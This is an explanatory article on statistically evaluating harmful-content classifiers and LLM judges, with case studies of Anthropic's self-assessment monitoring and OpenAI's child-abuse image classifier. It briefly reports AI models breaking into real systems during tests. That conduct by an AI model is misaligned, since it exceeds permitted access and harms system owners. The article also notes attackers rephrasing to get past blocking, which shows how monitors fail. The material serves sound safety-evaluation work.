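The company can correct a classifier's recall by applying the formula separately to flagged and unflagged messages. When the errors are unrelated, the judge marks about 776 of B's 950 flagged messages as harmful, and the formula corrects this to 860. The judge also marks about 304 of the 9,050 unflagged messages as harmful, and the formula corrects this to 140. The corrected recall is therefore 860 of 1,000, or 86%, which matches B's true recall.

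This calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both groups. If A shares the judge's misses, the assumption fails, and the formula gives A a recall of 87% instead of 78%. A would still rank above B after the correction, and the 87% would look plausible. For the copy of the judge, the error is obvious, because the formula estimates about 1,203 harmful messages among 1,080. To avoid both problems, the company needs to measure the judge's error rates in each group, using human labels from each candidate's flagged and unflagged messages.

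When harmful messages are rare, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated false positive rate. With one harmful message in 1,000, the invented judge marks 2.09% of messages. Using its true false positive rate of 2.0% gives the correct answer, 0.1%. But an estimate of 1.9% would roughly double the answer, and an estimate of 2.1% would make it negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, an error of one percentage point in the share marked would become an error of five points in the result.

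No correction can recover harm that the judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the judge flags nothing, the correction formula can only return zero or a negative number.

### Error bars that include the judge's mistakes

The company estimates the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty to every corrected figure. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected share:

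variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)².

Here *p* is the share of *n* messages that the judge marks as harmful, *r* is the judge's recall, and *f* is its false positive rate. The company estimates *f* from *m*₀ messages that people have confirmed are harmless, and *r* from *m*₁ messages that people have confirmed are harmful.

If the company treated the judge's labels on its 10,000 messages as correct, it would report that 10.8% are harmful, with a 95% interval of 10.2% to 11.4%, which excludes the true 10%. If people check 200 harmless and 200 harmful messages, the corrected interval is 7.8% to 12.2%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the judge's false positive rate, so checking harmless messages helps more. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the 400 checks. Here it would assign about 315 to harmless messages and 85 to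 harmful ones, which narrows the interval to 8.1% to 11.9%.

In simulations, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Researchers can also get an interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known labels, the judge identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 others as similar. The study resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates for the judge and recalculating the correction. This method accounts for related pairs from the same paper, but not for differences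 in the judge's error rates across kinds of pair.

Correcting for a judge's errors can remove an apparent result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared language models' behaviour under several test conditions. After correction, the interval for one difference between conditions included zero. Changing 7 of 600 labels was enough to remove another difference.

A company may therefore do better to use its human labels directly, depending on how common harmful messages are. In the invented test set, the corrected judge would be more precise. Its estimate of the harmful share would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, compared with about 2.9 if people labelled 400 random messages. But if one message in 1,000 were harmful, the corrected judge's standard error would be about five times that of the human labels alone, however many messages the judge read. Lee and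 colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a different way to combine the two kinds of label. It works as follows:

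1. The judge labels a large set of messages.
2. People label a small random sample from the same source, and the judge labels that sample too.
3. The analyst calculates how far the judge's average is from the human average on the small sample.
4. The analyst corrects the judge's average on the large set by that amount.

Suppose people find 40 harmful messages in a random sample of 400, and the judge marks 43 of the same 400. The judge's rate is too high by 0.75 percentage points. If it marks 10.8% of 10,000 other messages, subtracting that error gives a corrected estimate of 10.05%. The margin of error is about 1.7 points, and the company would need about 1,150 human labels to get the same margin without the judge.

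Later versions include a weight, λ, for the judge:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the small set.

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes its variance no larger than that of the human labels alone. With that choice, a poor judge wastes computation but doesn't make the estimate less precise, whereas it can with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

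The human-labeled sample must resemble the messages the company wants to measure. Suppose the company picks 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages for people to label. The judge marks 46% of these as harmful and people mark 50%, so the method raises the judge's figure for the large set by four points, to 14.8%, when the true figure is 10%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 10%, because it needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in the sample and the large set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, though a company that can draw a fresh random sample has less reason to.

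*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a company needs to buy to detect an effect of a given size, based on how accurate the machine labels are. If the company has several judges, it can use the method in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) to choose which judges label each item, based on their cost and accuracy. The method also allocates more human labels where the chosen judges leave the most uncertainty.

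### Anthropic's self-assessment study

Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which a model assesses each conversation it has just had, was scored against another model's labels. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5 the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. It flags 94% of the high-priority ones.

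The 78% figure is good evidence that self-assessment reproduces much of the stronger classifier's work. This is useful because self-assessment requires little extra computation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, puts the extra computation at under 2%, while some separate classifiers use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

The 78% is the share of conversations marked harmful by the stronger classifier that self-assessment also flags, not the share of harmful conversations that it catches. Suppose the stronger classifier had the invented judge's error rates and labelled 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. Self-assessment would flag about 842 of the 1,080 conversations that the classifier marked and 89 of the rest. Depending on how many of those flagged conversations were harmful, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 66%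 to 93%, and its true false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 3%. These ranges would be narrower if the stronger classifier were more accurate.

Training may have inflated the 78%. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the method on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and cannot expect it to detect harm that Mythos Preview misses. If the reference classifier misses the same harm, those errors do not lower the score. The article also reports that, at the same false positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. Larger models are probably better at detecting misuse, but some of the improvement could come from making more of the same mistakes as the reference classifier.

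Self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The article describes more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by one customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These finds show that the method adds to the company's other tools, but they cannot establish its recall, because nobody knows how many cases every tool missed.

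A high detection rate in monitoring doesn't make self-assessment a good filter. According to the article, attackers in a test succeeded 54% of the time with real-time blocking and 79% without it. Attackers who see a block can rephrase and try again, so Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring after the fact.

### Ranking and testing the judges

A company can choose a judge in the same two steps as a classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* suggests a measure for the ranking, which is how many human labels each automatic method saves. If judge labels are plentiful and λ is well chosen, the saving is the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Suppose the company compares the judge from earlier with a second one that has a higher recall and a higher false positive rate:

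| Invented judge | Human labels saved, 1 in 10 messages harmful | Human labels saved, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 2% | 72% | 4% |
| Recall 97%, false positive rate 5% | 63% | 2% |

The first judge wins in both columns, but on traffic where harm is rare it saves almost nothing.

The limits for the judge's absolute test depend on how the company will use the labels. If it will score classifiers against them without correction, a perfect classifier should be able to pass. Under the company's two limits, at least 95% of the messages the judge marks must then be harmful, and at most 1% of the messages it clears can be harmful. On the invented test set, a judge with a recall of 92% could wrongly mark at most 48 of the 9,000 harmless messages, or about 0.5%. Real classifiers also make errors of their own, so the company should set stricter limits than these.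 It can then test the judge against human labels with the same exact binomial bounds that it uses for classifiers.

A judge that passes once may not suit every comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of measured error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. The company should check this assumption for each candidate, and preferably avoid a judge that shares a base model or training labels with any candidate.

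### Labels that do not depend on another model

Testing a judge also requires reference labels. If a second judge supplies them, that judge needs testing too, so the company eventually needs labels it has some other reason to trust.

Human reviewers can supply the labels, ideally without seeing the judge's answer and with a second person checking their work. To rank two classifiers, reviewers need to label only the messages the classifiers treat differently, because the others cannot change the order. In the invented example, A alone catches 50 harmful messages and B alone catches 130. Suppose each also flags 60 harmless messages that the other does not. Reviewers then need to label only these 300 of the 10,000 messages to learn that B catches 80 more harmful messages with the same number of false positives.

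The absolute test is harder because the reviewers must also find the harmful messages that B missed. There are 140 of these among the 9,050 unflagged messages, so a random sample of 400 would contain about six of them.

Cases with known answers make it easier to test for misses. The company can write harmful messages itself, mix them with ordinary traffic, and count how many the judge marks. It can also use known incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three, but Anthropic later discovered a fourth in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but even if the four were a random sample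 of such incidents, the lower bound on the wider search's recall would be only 47%. They may also have been easier to find than incidents that nobody knows about. Planted messages have the same weakness if they are more blatant than real ones.

Agreement between experts shows how precise the labels can be. Suppose two experts each mark 1,000 of the 10,000 test messages as harmful, and 900 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of all messages but on only 82% of those that either marked. If the company scored one expert against the other, that expert's recall would be 90%, below the 95% requirement. The company has to settle the 200 disputed messages, for example by having a third expert decide, before it can test that requirement. Experts can also agree and be wrong, because those with the same training may overlook the same new kind of harm.

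## Combining the ranking with pass-or-fail tests

To find the best classifier among those that are good enough, a company has to rank its candidates and test them against its requirement. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how many labelled messages they need and in what a failure means. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks AI models' safeguards and also checks them against a minimum standard. It treats failing to meet the standard as informative, but does not certify a model as secure for meeting it.

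Whichever method the company uses must be able to reject every classifier, because a procedure that always picks a winner only ranks them.

### Three procedures

In test-then-rank, the company tests every candidate against the requirement and ranks only those that pass. All the candidates can share the same test messages, but each extra candidate is another chance for an unqualified classifier to pass by luck. If three classifiers had a true recall just below 95% and made independent errors, testing each at the 5% level would pass at least one about 14% of the time. Testing each at a third of that level, about 1.7%, keeps the chance of approving any unqualified classifier to at most 5%. The smallest test a classifier can pass then has 80 harmful messages instead of 59, and the classifier must catch all of them.

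This guarantee covers all the candidates together, so the company can use the same messages to rank those that pass and choose whichever it likes. The winner's measured recall will still be slightly too high on average. The main weakness of test-then-rank is that the test gets stricter as the number of candidates grows, so a good classifier may fail for lack of data.

In rank-then-test, the company ranks the candidates on one set of messages and tests only the winner on fresh ones. Because it tests only one candidate, it can use the full 5% level however many it ranked. But if the winner fails, the company still doesn't know whether the others would have passed. Suppose a fourth invented classifier, D, has a log loss of 0.145 and a true recall of 97% at the required false positive rate. If the company ranks by log loss, A comes first with 0.140 but fails the test, and the company never tests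 D. Ranking by recall at the working threshold would avoid this mistake.

A company that may want to try the runner-up should plan for it. It could test each of the top two candidates at the 2.5% level, which raises the smallest useful test from 59 harmful messages to 72, or it could reserve a second set of fresh messages.

The last procedure keeps the candidates that pass the test and are also in the model confidence set, which contains every candidate that might be the best. If the company runs both parts at the 2.5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that no unqualified classifier passes and that the confidence set includes the best candidate. Both parts can use the same messages. If several classifiers remain, the company can choose the cheapest.

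The overlap can be empty even when a good classifier exists. For example, a confidence set that ranks by log loss might exclude the only classifier that passes the recall test because its log loss is clearly worse. Using recall for both the ranking and the test makes this unlikely, because a classifier with higher recall than one that passes will usually pass too. With little data, the confidence set keeps almost every classifier, so the overlap rules out few beyond those that fail the test.

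The procedures also differ in how often they approve a good classifier. Suppose the company has 1,000 harmful messages in total, and one candidate has a true recall of 97%. For the recall limit alone, the chances are:

| Procedure | Misses allowed | Chance that the good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test-then-rank, 3 candidates | 35 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Test-then-rank, 20 candidates | 31 of 1,000 | 62% |
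| Rank on 200 messages, test the winner on 800 | 29 of 800 | 87%, if it ranks first |
| Overlap, 3 candidates | 33 of 1,000 | 75% |

Ranking classifiers on only 200 harmful messages can put the wrong one first. If the better classifier has one rival with a true recall of 94%, and the two make independent errors, the better one will come first only about nine times in ten. More rivals would make a wrong winner more likely.

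Test-then-rank is therefore the natural choice for a company with three candidates. Rank-then-test suits a company that has tried 20 sets of prompt instructions and doesn't want to test most of them properly. Using the overlap is worth the lower pass rate mainly when the company expects near-ties and cares about price.

### A, B and C

In the invented example, the company uses test-then-rank. With three candidates, each may miss at most 35 of the 1,000 harmful messages:

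| Invented candidate | Harmful messages missed | Misses allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 35 | Fails |
| B | 140 | 35 | Fails |
| C | 300 | 35 | Fails |

The procedure ends here because no candidates are left to rank. The company doesn't need to test the false positive limit separately, because a stricter threshold would only increase the number of harmful messages each classifier misses.

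If B had missed only 40 messages, the right result would have been "undecided" instead of a failure. With 140 misses, B is so far from passing that a larger test would not help, and it could pass only if at least 105 of those misses were due to mistakes in the reference labels.

The company should also decide, before it sees any results, what it will do if no classifier qualifies, so that it isn't tempted to lower the limit to one that B meets.

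### Withholding the system or narrowing its use

The company earlier estimated that its chatbot would cause 73 serious incidents a year without a classifier, and decided to accept at most four. It would expect about ten with B. If it cannot accept that number, it can withhold the chatbot until a better classifier is available. That prevents all the incidents, but denies the service to the people who would send 999,000 harmless messages a day.

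Another option is to change the use so that a lower recall is enough. Suppose the company offers the chatbot only to verified business customers, and expects 250 harmful messages a day from them instead of 1,000. Without a classifier, it would then expect about 18 incidents a year, so

minimum recall = 1 − 4/18.25 = 78%.

B might well meet that limit. The company would have to test it on messages from business customers, because its recall on them may not be 86%.

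The company could also remove whatever makes a missed message dangerous. If B misses 140 harmful messages a day, then to stay within four incidents a year, at most about one missed message in 12,800 can lead to an incident, instead of one in 5,000. Switching off web access or blocking a whole subject might achieve this. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

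Narrowing the use and then lowering the requirement is legitimate because the risk has changed. It becomes an excuse if the company later opens the chatbot to everyone and keeps the 78% limit.

### Sending uncertain messages to people

A classifier doesn't have to decide every case. The company can set two thresholds, block everything above the higher one, allow everything below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. This is called deferral.

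Suppose the company blocks messages automatically at the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. It then sets the lower threshold at one of the other measured points, where the classifier would flag 5% or 20% of harmless messages. On a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the results would be:

| Invented classifier and lower threshold | Harmful messages sent to reviewers | Harmless messages sent to reviewers | Recall if reviewers make no mistakes |
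|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5% | 150 | 39,960 | 93% |
| B, 5% | 60 | 39,960 | 92% |
| A, 20% | 210 | 189,810 | 99% |
| B, 20% | 90 | 189,810 | 95% |

A is the better classifier for this arrangement, although B is better on its own. Deferral can catch only the harmful messages that score in the uncertain range, and B gives very low scores to many of the ones it misses. The company should therefore rank its candidates by how well they perform within the system it plans to run.

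With A and the 20% threshold, the combined system could meet the recall requirement, but the reviewers would have to read about 190,000 messages a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and users would have to wait for the reviews.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a tenth of the harmful messages that reach them, A's recall falls from 99% to about 97%. If they wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones, they add almost 1,900 false positives a day and raise the overall false positive rate to about 1.2%, above the company's limit. The company would have to raise the higher threshold to compensate, and test the classifier and reviewers together.

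Pham and colleagues tested deferral with UniGuard, their guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its training penalizes poorly calibrated confidence, especially overconfidence. On development data, they chose the confidence threshold with the best F1 among those that let the model decide at least 80% of cases itself. Cases below the threshold would go to a person or a stronger model. They then applied the threshold to three benchmarks whose inputs differed from the training data. ATBench consists of AI agents' activity logs, while the task in PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench is to judge whether behaviour breaks a written policy.

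| Benchmark | Calibration penalty in training | Cases decided automatically | F1 on those cases | F1 on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Yes | 73% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| ATBench | No | 34% | 87.5% | 66.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | Yes | 78% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| PolicyGuardBench | No | 42% | 79.9% | 66.8% |
| DynaBench | Yes | 76% | 82.3% | 74.9% |
| DynaBench | No | 41% | 85.4% | 74.8% |

A company with enough reviewers for 20% of cases would have had to review 22% to 27% of cases with the calibration penalty, and 58% to 66% without it. Pham and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes confidence scores more useful for deciding which cases to defer. This is convincing as far as workload is concerned.

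The F1 columns are harder to interpret. The version without the penalty scores higher on the cases it decides, but it decides only the ones it is most confident about. A fairer comparison would have both versions decide the same share of cases. Even with the penalty, deferral helped unevenly. On PolicyGuardBench, deferring 22% of cases raised F1 by only 2.4 points, so the model must have been confident about many of its errors. F1 also doesn't show whether recall or the false positive rate meets a limit, and these results don't include reviewers' mistakes. Pham and colleagues advise using UniGuard as one part of a wider system with human oversight and a way to appeal.

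### Combining classifiers

The company could instead run both A and B and block a message if either flags it. A misses 22% of harmful messages and B misses 14%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%, of harmful messages, so the combined recall is 96.9%. This appears to meet the requirement that each classifier fails on its own.

Each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, so together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their false positives overlap. If the company lowers each classifier's false-positive limit to 0.5%, the total cannot exceed 1%, but each will catch fewer harmful messages. Suppose A's recall falls to 70% and B's to 82%. Even if their misses were independent, the combined recall would be 94.6%, just short of the requirement.

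The two classifiers' misses are also unlikely to be independent, because some harmful messages are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of the harmful messages are plainly worded and half are disguised. A misses 2% of the plain ones and 42% of the disguised ones, while B misses 1% and 27%, which average to the same 22% and 14% as before. Even if the classifiers' errors are independent within each half, 11.3% of the disguised messages and almost none of the plain ones get past both, so the combined recall is only 94.3%. Similar training data would make the misses overlap further. In the worst case, A misses everything that B misses, so adding A to B catches nothing new.

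The company can count how often the two classifiers' results overlap. In the earlier comparison, A and B both caught 730 harmful messages, A alone caught 50, and B alone caught 130. Both flagged the same 30 harmless messages, and each flagged another 60 that the other did not.

| Invented case | Recall if either flags | False positive rate if either flags |
|---|---|---|
| Misses independent | 96.9% | 1% to 2% |
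| A misses everything B misses | 86% | 1% to 2% |
| Counts from the test set | 91% | 1.7% |

By these counts, the combination breaks both limits. Blocking only the messages that both classifiers flag would reduce the false positive rate to 0.3% but also reduce recall to 73%.

A combination of A and B is a new candidate and has to pass the same test as any other. If the company thought of combining them only after seeing how they performed, it needs fresh messages for that test.

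Classifiers that check different things may be more useful together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and images going into the image generator and then checks the finished image. OpenAI blocks generation if an input violates its policy, and blocks the finished image if it violates the policy. The output check can catch a harmful image even when the request looked harmless and passed the input check. But if the same model does both checks, it may miss the same kinds of harm in each.

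### Is a weak classifier better than none?

B would prevent about 63 of the 73 expected incidents a year. It fails the requirement because the remaining ten are more than the company wanted. But if the chatbot is already running and will keep running, there is a strong argument for using B anyway, because without it users would be exposed to every harmful message while the company looked for something better.

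The argument fails for a chatbot that isn't yet available, because the company could choose not to release it, which would cause no incidents. Releasing it with B is less dangerous than releasing it without a classifier, but that was never the company's standard.

False alarms also count against B, which in real traffic blocks about 12 harmless messages for each harmful one it catches. That may be too many if the goal is to stop mild insults, but hardly if it is to stop help with weapons.

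A less visible risk is false assurance. Once a classifier is in place, the company may reduce its review staff, switch on a riskier feature or tell customers that the service is protected. B misses 14% of harmful messages, so harmful traffic would have to rise about sevenfold to bring incidents back to their level without B. Dismissing a review team could cancel the benefit sooner if the team had been catching most of the harm.

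This is a good reason to be honest about B's status, but it doesn't justify leaving B switched off in a running service. The company can record that B does not meet its requirement, keep its other safeguards unchanged, and set a date for testing replacements. Even if the company can't trust itself to do this, withholding B won't make the chatbot safer.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

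For example, in November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. ROOST, which makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing and reporting harmful content, worked with OpenAI on the launch. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains where such a classifier fits. Organisations already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly created image has no fingerprint on file, so they need a classifier to find it. The two methods complement each other far better than two similar classifiers would.

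With the release, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs. Its sections cover how OpenAI selected the launch version, offline tests, tests on real traffic, trials by early partners and known limitations.

The main result, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), is relative. OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flags 1,000 images, the new one flags 520, so its precision is about 1.9 times as high (1,000/520). If, hypothetically, 100 of those 1,000 images are abusive, precision rises from 10% to about 19%, and false alarms fall from 900 to 420.

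If the new classifier's 520 flags include all the abusive images that the old tool found, at most 520 of the old tool's 1,000 flags were correct, and at least 48% were false alarms.

Halving the number of flags substantially helps the people who review them and the users whose innocent images would otherwise come under suspicion. But it doesn't show how many abusive images the tools miss. Both tools find the same share, which could be 60% or 95%, and a buyer who requires a minimum recall needs to know that figure too.

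The early partners' results don't supply it. One partner, fal, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which measures precision at a strict threshold. Another, invideo AI, found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends partly on its rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which measures recall for only one kind of material. ROOST notes that the model card also explains why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a held-out test set.

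The model card's results by group are closer to an absolute test. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed the other 38.7%, about two and a half to four times the share it missed in the other groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 100 abusive images tagged as Black, the standard error of the 61.3% would be about five percentage points.

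An overall limit could hide this difference. Suppose that a tenth of a buyer's abusive images are tagged as Black, and that the classifier catches 61.3% of these and 88% of the rest. Its overall recall is about 85%, so it could meet an overall limit of 80%. If the buyer required 80% for every group, the classifier would fail, even if it was the best on the market. The buyer would then have to decide what else to do for the children it was most likely to miss.

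Rodriguez and colleagues say the disparity raises a serious concern about unequal protection. If the test images are true to life, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for making the gap visible, but argue that it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They think other providers probably have similar gaps and should look for them too. They add that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

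Their assessment comes from outside OpenAI but isn't entirely independent of the launch, because co-author Camille François works at ROOST. The criticism is specific enough to judge on its merits, and the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the classifier being good. They also caution that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the 61.3% is an imprecise guide to which images the classifier handles badly.

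ROOST also mentions in the model card that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. An organisation that needs to screen video has no evidence either way, so the result for that use is "undecided".

Despite these gaps, organisations that would otherwise rely on hash matching alone have a strong case for using the classifier, because hash matching cannot find new images of any child. The conditions of access also reduce the risk of false assurance. ROOST says that OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which helped OpenAI build the classifier. The greater danger is in how people treat images that the classifier does not flag. For example, if investigators used its scores to decide which reports to read first, cases involving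 Black children might wait longer.

A buyer would struggle to run any of the three procedures on the products available. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for most of the third-party classifiers that platforms disclose using to detect new abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. With so few candidates, testing all of them would take little extra data. But abuse images are illegal to possess in most places, so an ordinary company cannot assemble a test set. It can estimate precision from the flags its reviewers check, but it has no comparable way to find out what a classifier missed.

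In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of these systems, and ROOST has begun research into their accuracy. An organisation with lawful access to the images could run such a benchmark, ranking the products and testing whether each one meets a minimum recall for every group. Until such a benchmark exists, buyers depend on developers' own recall figures, and only OpenAI among these developers has published a model card.
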